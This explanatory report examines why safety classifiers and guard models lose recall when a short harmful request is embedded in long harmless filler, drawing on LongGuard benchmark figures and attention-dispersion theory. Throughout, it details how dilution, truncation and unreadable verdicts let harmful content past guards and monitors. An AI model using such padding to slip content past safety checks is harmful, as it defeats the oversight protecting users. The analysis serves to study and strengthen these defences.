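# Why sequence classifiers miss rare signals in long inputs

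## How a classifier turns a long text into one verdict

A sequence classifier is a program that gives a single label to a whole sequence, such as a text. A spam filter is a familiar example. Chatbot companies use safety classifiers, which label a user's request or a chatbot's answer "safe" or "unsafe", so that they can stop an exchange about, say, building a weapon. These classifiers do fairly well on short texts, but in long texts they often miss a harmful passage that they would flag on its own. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them and found that the fraction of harmful inputs they caught fell by about 50 percentage points, on average, as the inputs grew from 256 words to 32,768.

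The running example is a harmful request of 20 tokens placed in a longer, harmless text. Tokens are the words, parts of words and punctuation marks that a language model splits its input into. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly three-quarters of a word, so the request is about 15 words long. The request is the needle, and the harmless text around it is the filler. The needle share is the needle's length divided by the length of the whole input.

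| Input length in tokens | Rough length in words | Needle share | Filler tokens per needle token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 190 | 7.8% | 12 |
| 32,768 | 25,000 | 0.06% | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 0.002% | 50,000 |

The last row is fairly realistic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a context window (the most text the model can take in at once) of one million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on prompts nearly that long, made by putting a harmful request before, after or among whole code repositories.

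### From tokens to a score

Nearly all the classifiers in this report run on a transformer, the type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. One part of each layer processes each token's vector separately. Only the other part, attention, moves information between tokens, so a rare signal in the middle of a text must pass through attention to affect a verdict at the end.

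Attention works as follows. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes that token's query and computes the dot product with every token's key, divided by a constant. The result is the attention logit, a measure of how well query and key match. The softmax function then turns the logits $e_1, \dots, e_n$ into weights:

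$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(e_k)}$$

The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are positive and add up to one, so adding tokens reduces the weight of those already there. For example, three tokens with logits 3, 1 and 0 have weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. If ten more tokens with logit 0 are added, the first token's weight drops to 59%, even though its logit is still 3, because the softmax denominator has grown.

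A transformer runs several of these operations side by side in each layer (eight in the original). Each operation, called a head, has its own matrices, so one head can track grammar while another tracks something else. In chat models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so filler that comes before the needle holds no information about it. Only the last token can draw on the whole input, which is why all of the model's predictions depend on that token's vector, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*.

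The weighted sum doesn't depend on word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector to encode the token's position, hoping this would let the model handle texts longer than any in its training. A common later method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that the logit depends on the distance between two tokens. With either method, the model learns only from positions within its training window, which is the length of the longest input in its training.

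The classifier now has one vector per token, whether the text has 256 tokens or a million, and it must produce a single number for the verdict. Pooling reduces the many to one. A classifier can average over all tokens, take the highest-scoring token, or keep only the last token's vector. Before or after pooling, it also turns vectors into scores, usually by taking a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applying a sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the final score exceeds a threshold, the label is "unsafe".

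### Three kinds of safety classifier

Guard models, activation probes and prompted language models all follow some version of these steps, but they reduce the sequence to one verdict at different points.

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) to label prompts or responses. The pattern goes back to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word, using three-quarters of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. The score is the probability of that first word. The model produces this word from the last input position, so all the evidence in the input has to reach that position, which Chen and colleagues call the decision token. They measure how strongly the model favours "unsafe" over "safe" there by the margin, which is the raw score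 of "unsafe" minus that of "safe". (These raw scores are also called logits, but they rate possible next words, not the match between a query and a key.) If those two words are the only candidates, a margin of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of "unsafe", a margin of 0 to 50%, and a margin of −2 to 12%.

An activation probe is much smaller. It takes the vectors that some other model, usually the chatbot itself, has already computed in one of its layers, and runs a small classifier on them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the simplest form, which scores every position $t$ separately:

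$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

$\psi_t$ is the vector at that position, $W$ and $b$ are the parameters the probe learns, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot has to compute the vectors anyway. But it produces one score per token, so the designer of a simple probe has to choose a pooling rule, an explicit formula that combines the scores into one verdict. A guard model combines information across tokens inside attention, where training can shape how it is done.

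The third option is to prompt a general language model, which receives the text with an instruction to judge it and writes an answer. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini models in this way and read the decision off the written reply, so there was no numerical threshold to set. The model again condenses the text through attention, but one difference could matter for long inputs. A model that reasons before it answers produces many tokens, and it runs new attention queries over the whole input for each one, so a rare signal that gets little weight at one step has further chances at later steps.

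Some systems fit more than one of these categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents models fine-tuned to read a developer's written policy and reason about it before giving a verdict, which makes them guard models by training and something like prompted models in use. Streaming guards depart further from the pattern. The one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each token of a response as the chatbot produces it, so it has no single decision token. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) explain in *HaloGuard 2.0* how their streaming guard reaches one verdict. It gives a probability of harm at every response token, and the verdict becomes permanently "unsafe" once a single token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. This works much like taking a maximum, because harmless text later on cannot reverse the verdict. However, each probability is still computed using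 attention over all the preceding text, so a streaming guard avoids only part of the problem.

### Two error rates and one threshold

Two numbers describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. Unsafe recall is the fraction of unsafe inputs that it flags; the ones it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the fraction of safe inputs that it flags. A classifier that flags 900 of 1,000 unsafe inputs and 100 of 100,000 safe ones has an unsafe recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Lowering the threshold can raise either number but never reduces it.

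Google advises machine-learning developers to watch recall when misses are worse than false alarms, and the false positive rate when false alarms are worse. Both measures matter for safety classifiers. Misses can be dangerous, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a small false positive rate means many blocked users. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in one of their experiments so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

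How well a threshold of this kind works depends on the texts used to set it. Guard models are trained and tested almost entirely on short text, according to Chen and colleagues. Harm in that text tends to be easy to find. In the first of the two corpora that Lenin and colleagues used for their English guard, only 2.2% of the unsafe responses contained anything safe before the harm began. A developer who tunes a threshold on such data fits it to the scores of short examples with concentrated harm. If longer inputs raise or lower the scores, the error rates change because the threshold stays fixed.

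When a classifier's threshold is set on short texts, its error rates can change greatly on long ones, through either more missed attacks or more false positives. Kramár and colleagues set every probe's threshold on short prompts and then tested the probes on very long ones. A probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. Another probe, which relies on the highest-scoring tokens, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, compared with about 1% of ordinary short ones. Perfect recall is worth very little with that many false positives, so recall figures deserve some suspicion when they are reported without a false positive rate at the same length.

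Whether changing the threshold can solve the problem depends on how filler shifts the scores. If filler lowers every score by the same amount, unsafe inputs still rank above safe ones, and a separate threshold for long inputs would correct for the shift. If filler makes the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold can fully separate them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding harmless Wikipedia documents to the input pushed guard models towards "safe" overall, which hid unsafe content but also reduced false alarms on safe queries. This is some evidence that filler lowers scores for both groups, but it doesn't rule out overlap as well.

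### Three candidate mechanisms

Why would the scores move at all? Three explanations follow fairly directly from the steps above.

Dispersion means that every attention weight falls towards zero as the number of tokens grows. Veličković and colleagues prove that it eventually happens whenever the logits stay within fixed bounds. If dispersion is why a classifier misses the needle, the damage should depend on how many other tokens there are and how close their logits are to the needle's. It should build up gradually, with no sudden change at the edge of the training window, and the needle's position in the text should hardly matter.

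Position failure means the position encoding produces patterns at long range that did not occur in training, so attention goes wrong. The loss should then depend on the distance between the needle and the decision token, or on whether the input is longer than the training window, and it can be abrupt. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model with RoPE on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. The model retrieved a planted item in 100% of tests at that length and in 0% at twice the length. Doubling the number of competing tokens seems far too little to explain that drop. Rescaling the rotations, without retraining, brought the figure back to 99%, but the method also sharpens attention somewhat, so this is not a perfectly clean test of position alone.

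Pooling loss occurs when a classifier averages a few telling tokens with many uninformative ones. It should depend only on the share of needle tokens in the input and the pooling rule. With average pooling, the 20 needle tokens contribute 1/128 as much to the final score in a 32,768-token input as in a 256-token one. With max pooling, they contribute the same amount at both lengths, provided their own scores have not changed.

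In guard models, dispersion and pooling loss are hard to distinguish because attention at the decision token is itself a weighted average. Unlike a plain average, though, attention can give the needle more weight than other tokens, up to a limit set by its logits.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* suggests a simpler possible explanation, that guard models have learned to associate encyclopaedic prose with safe content or that they default to "safe" when extra context makes them uncertain. Training could produce either habit without any flaw in attention, position encoding or pooling.

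Making the input longer cannot separate these accounts. Going from 256 to 32,768 tokens in the running example multiplies the competing tokens, lowers the needle share and, if the needle stays at the start, increases its distance from the decision token. Experiments have to vary these factors separately. Moving the needle to the end of the text shortens the distance without changing the needle share or the number of tokens. Applying a different pooling rule to the same activations leaves attention and position unchanged. Filling the input with copies of the needle removes the dilution without changing the length, and Chen and colleagues included this control in their benchmark.

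## How much detection falls with length, and whether dilution or length is to blame

The 50-point fall in recall comes from a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026. Their needles are safe and unsafe prompts and chatbot responses from 17 existing safety benchmarks. The prompts from one benchmark average 8 words, and the responses from another average 272. The filler is English Wikipedia text in chunks of up to 2,048 characters. A harmful passage in the filler would have made some labels wrong, so the researchers ran a set of guard models over the chunks and removed any that even one model marked as unsafe.

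They then built inputs of eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768, and put one needle in each, at one of five positions. This gave 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe inputs at every length. Each input has the same correct label as its needle. They tested 13 guard models, two of which have both a strict and a loose setting, so there are 15 sets of results. The table shows unsafe recall, in percent, for seven of them.

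| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
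| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 |

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard detect unsafe inputs at about the same rate when the inputs are short. At 32,768 words, WildGuard flagged 2 of the 2,200 unsafe inputs and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard flagged about 1,500. It isn't clear why GPT-OSS-SafeGuard holds up better. It reasons before it answers, but so do GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning, and their detection rates fell by 44 and 63 points. It is also the largest of the 13 models, with 20 billion parameters, but the detection rate of the next largest, LlamaGuard4 with 12 billion, fell to 7%.

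For three of the guards, recall rose at some point as the input grew, although Chen and colleagues describe the fall as monotonic. NemotronGuardV2's recall dropped to 17.1% at 4,096 words and then rose to 25.1%. Recall for NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 rose at the last step, by 2.8 and 0.3 points respectively.

### Safe inputs and the threshold

Safe recall, the fraction of safe inputs that a guard lets through, hardly changed on average. Chen and colleagues report a fall of 1.3 points, but the rows of their table average to a rise of 1.3 points. Safe recall rose in 11 of the 15 configurations, by about 8 points on average, so those guards had become more inclined to answer "safe" whatever the needle was. It fell in the other four, the same four that often produced no readable verdict.

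Qwen3Guard-Gen offers some evidence that a lower threshold for long inputs wouldn't fix the problem, despite the general drift towards "safe". Its middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe in the strict setting and safe in the loose setting, so the two settings work like two thresholds on one model. At 32,768 words, the strict setting flagged 33.5% of unsafe inputs and 4.8% of safe ones. At 256 words, the loose setting flagged 56.5% of unsafe inputs and 3.6% of safe ones. Recall was 23 points higher on the short inputs, at a slightly lower false positive rate. So the filler made the scores of safe and unsafe inputs overlap more, rather than just lowering them all.

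### Filler against repeated needles

Chen and colleagues ran a control that filled the input with copies of the needle, which shows how much of the loss in detection remains without filler. They used the same eight lengths and only unsafe needles.

| Input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle in filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Needle repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

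These figures are means over the 13 models, using the strict setting where there are two. If the effects of length and dilution are additive, length accounts for about a third of the loss and dilution for the rest. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that dilution is the main cause. However, their abstract attributes the failure to dilution "rather than to absolute length", and the 18-point loss from length seems too large to support that claim.

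They also sorted the filler inputs by needle share. When the needle made up at least half of the input, the guards caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. This fits dilution but is weak evidence for it, because the inputs with the smallest needle shares are also mostly the longest ones. A better test would compare a short needle in a short input with a long needle in a long input, at the same share.

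The repetition control has its own weakness, because it multiplies the evidence as well as removing the dilution. The 15-word request from the running example would appear about 2,200 times in an input of 32,768 words, at every distance from the decision token, and the guard would need to detect only one copy. A guard that could read only the last 1,000 words would do well on repeated needles but miss most needles buried in filler. Comparing the two results would then suggest that dilution caused the whole loss, when the cause was length.

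Repetition could also bias the result the other way. Thousands of copies of one request are probably unlike anything in a guard's training data, so a guard might fail because the text is strange rather than long. This error can be at most 17.9 points, whereas the first could in principle hide a much larger effect of length. So one-third is a rough figure and may well be too low.

### Different kinds of filler

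Comparing different fillers at the same length avoids some of these problems. In the main benchmark, half of the inputs were filled with randomly chosen Wikipedia chunks. The other half were filled with the chunks most similar to the needle, which the researchers found using an embedding model, a model that turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. Each needle appeared with both kinds of filler, at the same length and position.

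Recall was higher with the related filler at all eight lengths, by 1.7 to 4.5 points, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only clear exception among the guards. This is a bit surprising, because if filler lowers recall by competing with the needle for attention, one might expect text on the same topic to compete harder. Chen and colleagues suggest a priming effect, in which related text makes the guard more sensitive to the risky subject. Alternatively, an article about explosives might raise the score a little whether or not the needle is harmful, in which case false alarms would rise too. The gain from related filler is small compared with a loss of 50 points.

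Replacing Wikipedia altogether makes more of a difference. Chen and colleagues put 800 of the needles into three other fillers and ran six of the guards on them:

| Filler | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Source code | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% |

Each figure is based on only about 50 unsafe needles, but detection falls sharply in every row. Guards also miss needles in chats and code, which weakens one of the simpler explanations, that they have learned to associate encyclopaedic prose with safe content. The content of the filler still matters, because detection of the same needles was 15 points higher in 256 words of code than in 256 words of conversation. Neither length alone nor the needle's share of the input alone would produce that gap.

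### Inputs that exceed the context window

Long inputs can also make a guard miss a needle because of truncation rather than attention. When a text exceeds the model's context window, some programs that run these models reject it, while others truncate it by cutting off the beginning or the end. If the needle was in the part they cut, the guard never receives it, and improving the guard itself would not help.

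LongGuard measures length in words, so it is easy to overlook that its 32,768-word inputs may exceed a guard's context window. At three-quarters of a word per token, they come to about 43,700 tokens, and the guard's own instructions add more. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard are both fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen3-8B. Qwen gives its context length as 32,768 tokens, or 131,072 with YaRN, a method that stretches the window by rescaling RoPE's rotations. YaRN is off by default, and *Davinci-Tool* (2026) explains that the released configuration allows 40,960 positions without rescaling. *Davinci-Tool* kept this limit when testing Qwen3-8B on tasks with many tool calls, and got no valid scores because the interactions exceeded it.

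Some of LongGuard's longest inputs may also have exceeded a guard's context window. Chen and colleagues mention YaRN settings for YuFeng-XGuard and PolyGuard, so these two should have had large enough windows. Their recall still fell by 18 and 24 points between 16,384 and 32,768 words. Recall for Qwen3Guard-Gen, which apparently ran without YaRN, fell by 29 points. A shorter context window could explain the larger drop, but recall fell by most of that amount even in the two guards whose windows should have been large enough.

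ShieldGemma looks more like a case of overflow. Its backbone is Gemma 2, and the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives a context length of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,100 words. At 16,384 and 32,768 words, ShieldGemma let every input through, safe or unsafe, which suggests a breakdown rather than a gradual weakening. But its recall had already fallen from 41.5% to 6.7% by 4,096 words, or about 5,500 tokens, which is well within the context length.

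Recall on prompts with the needle at the very end also hints at truncation. These prompts had been among the easier ones, but at the longest length recall on them dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%, as it would if a program cut off the end of the text. The repetition control would not reveal such a cut, because many copies would remain whichever part the program removed.

Truncation could probably explain less than half of the overall loss. Mean recall across the 15 configurations fell from 73.1% to 43.8% by 4,096 words, which is 29 of the 50 points lost. Inputs of that length, about 5,500 tokens, fit into the context window of every backbone in the test, so truncation could explain that part of the loss only if the software had imposed a much lower limit than the models did.

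The backbones also handle longer texts fairly well on a different task. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on RULER, a benchmark that includes finding planted items in long inputs. With YaRN on, Qwen3-8B scored 96.3 at 4,000 tokens and 91.2 at 32,000. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PolyGuard's backbone, scored 96.7 and 89.4. Qwen3Guard-Gen, by contrast, lost 17 points of recall between 4,096 and 16,384 words, or roughly 5,500 and 22,000 tokens. The comparison somewhat favors the backbones, because a retrieval question specifies what to find, while a guard must detect any of a dozen kinds of harm without that information. Still, the RULER scores suggest that inputs of this length don't by themselves stop such a model from finding a short passage.

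### Verdicts that software cannot read

Guard models sometimes fail to give a verdict in the required format, so the software can't extract a label. Chen and colleagues counted every such output as a miss if the needle was unsafe and as a false alarm if it was safe. At 32,768 words, this happened with 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs, 36.0% of NemotronGuardV3's, 7.5% of NemotronGuardV2's and 6.5% of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's. This almost never happened with the other guards.

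At the longest length, Chen and colleagues scored 43% of the safe inputs as false alarms for WildGuard, and most of those were probably unreadable outputs. WildGuard's recall would stay below 1% even without the unreadable outputs, because it flagged only 2 unsafe inputs in all. Unreadable outputs matter more for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. If they were spread evenly over safe and unsafe inputs, they account for up to 6.5 of the 14.8 points it lost, and its ability to recognise harm declined even less than the table suggests.

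Unreadable outputs might also explain the odd recovery of NemotronGuardV2. Between 4,096 and 32,768 words, its recall rose by 8 points on unsafe inputs and by almost 4 on safe ones. Producing fewer unreadable outputs would raise recall on both, whereas flagging more inputs as unsafe would raise it on unsafe inputs but lower it on safe ones.

Unreadable outputs also affect the estimate of what length does on its own. Averaged over the 13 models, 7% of outputs were unreadable at the longest length with filler. If the inputs with repeated needles produced as many, about 7 points of the 17.9-point drop in the control came from broken formatting. That part of the drop would still be an effect of length and would matter to anyone who relies on the guard, but it would not be a failure to detect harm.

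The effect of an unreadable verdict depends on the software around the guard. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *wild guard* describes a wrapper for WildGuard that fails closed, meaning it treats the text as not valid if the verdict on the request is missing. This rule would block attacks that produce unreadable verdicts instead of letting them through. But with a guard that fails on two-fifths of long inputs, it would also block about two-fifths of harmless long texts.

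### Changing the share without changing the length

A different experiment avoids both truncation and the flaw in the repetition control. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which are general language models not trained as guards. They gave each model a numbered list of sentences, averaging about 30 tokens each, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences were drawn at random from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Recall is the fraction of harmful sentences that the model lists, so adding more of them does not make the task easier in the way that repeating needles does for a guard, which has to catch only one.

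One set of tests used lists of 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens and varied the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Recall rose with the harmful share at every length, which is good evidence for dilution because the length did not change. Recall also fell as the lists grew longer, so length seems to matter too, although a longer list also means more items to report.

In another set, they fixed the number of harmful sentences and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. Recall fell again, and so did precision, the fraction of flagged sentences that were harmful. Precision fell partly because more harmless sentences give more chances for a false alarm. The models flagged close to the true number of harmful sentences, even though many of their choices were wrong. Apparently they could estimate how many harmful sentences a list contained better than they could identify them. A guard only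 has to decide whether there is any harm, so its job may be somewhat easier.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept every input within the model's context window, so overflow does not explain these results. They found the same pattern at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens in the two models with 32,000-token windows. One of these models, Mistral-7B, is a version of WildGuard's backbone. WildGuard's recall fell from 76% to 14% as inputs grew from 1,024 to 4,096 words, which would fill at most about a sixth of a 32,000-token window.

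Ghorbanpour and Fraser report that performance was best when about a quarter of the text was harmful and got worse when the share was higher. The decline comes from their measure, which averages performance on harmful and harmless sentences, so it isn't an exception to dilution. Recall on harmful sentences kept rising up to a share of 50%, while the models made more mistakes on harmless ones.

The models also found explicit insults more reliably than implicit ones, which depend on what a sentence implies rather than on its words. Even when judging single sentences from the offensive-language dataset, without filler, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of the explicit cases and 59% of the implicit ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser compared the two kinds in long lists at only one length, 1,500 tokens, so it remains unclear whether detection of implicit harm also falls faster as the text grows. They also found that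 harmful sentences were generally easier to detect near the beginning of the list.

The lists are artificial, made up of unconnected sentences, and their harmful share never goes below 5%, compared with 0.06% in the longest version of the running example. The models are also small by 2026 standards, but greater size does not remove the problem. Frontier models used as monitors in 2026 also missed more harmful actions when the transcripts were very long.

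## Why softmax attention spreads out as inputs grow

Veličković and colleagues prove that softmax attention must disperse as inputs grow. A lemma shows that softmax weights shrink towards zero if the logits stay within fixed limits, and a theorem shows that a transformer's logits do stay within such limits. Both results concern inputs that grow without limit, so whether a guard model misses a rare signal at 32,768 words depends on the size of its logits.

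### The limits on each weight

Take one attention head and one query, and suppose that all $n$ logits lie between $m$ and $M$. The difference $M - m$ is the spread, $\delta$. Softmax can also have a temperature $\theta$, which divides every logit before the exponential. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between logits, and ordinary attention has $\theta = 1$. The weight of token $k$ is then

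$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(e_k/\theta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(e_j/\theta)}$$

The numerator is at most $\exp(M/\theta)$. The denominator has $n$ terms of at least $\exp(m/\theta)$ each. Dividing the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator gives an upper limit, and the opposite choice gives a lower one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\exp(-\delta/\theta) \;\le\; \alpha_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\exp(\delta/\theta)$$

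If $\delta$ and $\theta$ stay fixed while $n$ grows, both limits fall in proportion to $1/n$. Attention therefore disperses in the exact sense that, for any positive $\varepsilon$, there is a length beyond which no token has a weight above $\varepsilon$.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) defines dispersion through entropy instead. The entropy of the attention weights, $H = -\sum_k \alpha_k \ln \alpha_k$, is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens have the same weight. Dispersion is complete if $H / \ln n$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Softmax with bounded logits meets this definition too. If the logits differ by at most $\delta$ and the temperature is $\theta$, no weight exceeds $\exp(\delta/\theta)/n$, so the entropy is at least $\ln n - \delta/\theta$. Because $\delta/\theta$ is fixed, $H / \ln n$ tends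 to 1.

At $\theta = 1$, the ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their logits, whatever the length of the input. If a needle token has 300 times the weight of a filler token in a short text, it also does in a long one, provided the logits are the same. The needle's share of the attention falls because there are many more filler tokens. Dispersion therefore doesn't necessarily make the weights equal, although *SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes it that way.

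Hu and colleagues give the same two conditions, bounded logits and a fixed temperature, in their summary of later work. Adaptive temperature and logarithmic scaling let the temperature vary, while entmax replaces softmax with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero.

### Why a transformer's logits have limits

The lemma is useful only if logits don't grow with the input, and the theorem proves that they don't in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 tokens, so only 50,257 different vectors can enter its first layer, and they all lie within some finite region. The part of each layer that processes vectors separately is a continuous function, so it maps a closed, finite region to another one. Attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which cannot lie outside the region that the values span, however many there are.

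So the vectors in every layer stay within a bounded region that depends on the model's parameters but not on $n$. Queries, keys and their dot products are bounded in the same way, so the lemma applies to every head that attends to the whole input.

The theorem does not include a position encoding, but RoPE would not change the conclusion. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, and the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so the logits stay bounded. A penalty that keeps growing with distance could change the conclusion, because the logits would then have no lower limit. Tran and colleagues give a counterexample with unbounded logits, in which the logit of the $j$-th token is $\ln(1/j^2)$ and the first token keeps at least 61% of the weight at any length. But this head favours a fixed position, so it wouldn't help a classifier find a needle that could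 be anywhere. A head that attends only to a fixed window of nearby tokens also avoids dispersion, but it cannot reach a distant needle directly.

### When a small weight forces an error

Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on a fixed number of its inputs, however many inputs there are. A maximum is sharp, but an average isn't, because it depends on every input. A safety classifier has to compute something close to a maximum, since one harmful passage makes the whole text unsafe.

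Their appendix proves that a classifier with a single attention head must eventually get such a task wrong. The task is to name the rank of the highest item in a set. One input contains a high item $a$ and $n-1$ copies of a lower item $b$, and another contains only copies of $b$. If $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are the vectors that the head averages, its outputs for the two inputs are

$$\alpha f(a) + (1-\alpha) f(b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(b)$$

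Computers store numbers with a limited relative precision, $\varepsilon$. Once $n$ exceeds $\exp(\delta/\theta)/\varepsilon$, the weight $\alpha$ is below $\varepsilon$ and the first output rounds to the second. The classifier then gives both inputs the same answer, so at least one answer is wrong.

For a spread of 5.69 and bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format with a precision of about 0.008, this happens at roughly 38,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, it happens at about 2.5 billion tokens. These figures are rough because rounding depends on the size of $\alpha f(a)$ relative to $f(b)$, not on $\alpha$ alone. Errors could begin much earlier, since the rest of the network has to respond differently to the two outputs, and a difference in the last digit may not be enough.

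The appendix only sketches a proof for deep transformers. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve the information about $a$ at $a$'s own position. But that information can reach the last token only through an attention head, and when the input is long enough, attention in all of those heads has dispersed.

### How large a gap the needle needs

Suppose that one needle token has a logit that exceeds all the others by a gap $g$, and that the others are equal. With $\theta = 1$, its weight is

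$$\alpha = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in the heads of two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. The gap cannot exceed the spread, so a head with the 2B model's average spread has a gap of at most 5.69. The widest spread in the 2B model was 14.78.

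| Input length in tokens | Needle weight, gap 5.69 | Needle weight, gap 14.78 | Gap needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 | 0.9999 | 5.5 |
| 32,768 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.72 | 13.8 |

The needle keeps half the attention weight when $e^g = n - 1$, so the gap $g$ must be $\ln(n-1)$. Each doubling of the input adds only about 0.69 to the required gap. But if the gap stays at 5.69, a head that gives the needle more than half its weight at 256 tokens gives it less than 1% at 32,768.

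The theorem guarantees that all of these heads eventually disperse, but the table also shows that some could stay focused on one token at any practical input length. A gap equal to the widest spread in Gemma 2B would keep most of the weight on one token among a million. In Gemma 7B, where the widest spread was 32.74, the corresponding head could keep half its weight on one token among about 165 trillion.

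The measurements don't show which tokens these wide gaps separate, though. Heads often put a lot of weight on the first token of a text, whatever that token is, which is called an attention sink. A head could have a very wide spread for that reason and still be useless for finding a needle.

Assuming equal filler logits also understates how high the needle's logit must be. If the filler logits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the needle's logit has to exceed their average by about 2 more than the table gives, because the filler tokens with the highest logits contribute most of the softmax denominator.

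### Dispersion in trained networks

To observe dispersion in isolation, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head on a simple task. Each input is a set of items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes. The network must output the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items, then tested it on larger sets and averaged the results over ten training runs.

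| Items in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% |
| 256 | 81.3% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The attention weights were sharp at the training sizes and spread out steadily as the sets grew, with no sudden change just past 16 items.

However, the task also gets harder as the set grows. The expected difference between the two highest priorities is about 0.06 among 16 items and 0.00006 among 16,384, so the head has to separate items that are nearly tied. Sometimes it gave a wrong item the highest logit, which is a separate failure from dispersion. Adaptive temperature, which sharpens the weights at test time, never raised accuracy by more than four points. A harmful request in an article about gardening is not nearly tied with the text around it, so these accuracies probably overstate how much dispersion alone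 would harm a classifier.

The researchers also asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a sequence and measured the entropy of the attention heads in its first layer. Their plot shows attention becoming less sharp as the sequence lengthens. Entropy is an imperfect measure because its maximum, $\ln n$ for $n$ tokens, also rises with length. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024) found that Llama 2 models often failed to retrieve a needle at the lengths and positions where attention entropy was high. This is a correlation, and those inputs were also longer than the models' training window.

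A retrieval experiment separates dispersion from distance more cleanly. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of documents and a query and output the relevant document's code. Position numbers restart at each document and the query always begins at position 300, so adding documents does not increase the distance between the query and the relevant document. Training used 256 documents at a time. On web-search questions, the model found the right document 95.8% of the time among 500 documents but only 0.2% among 10,000, or about a million tokens.

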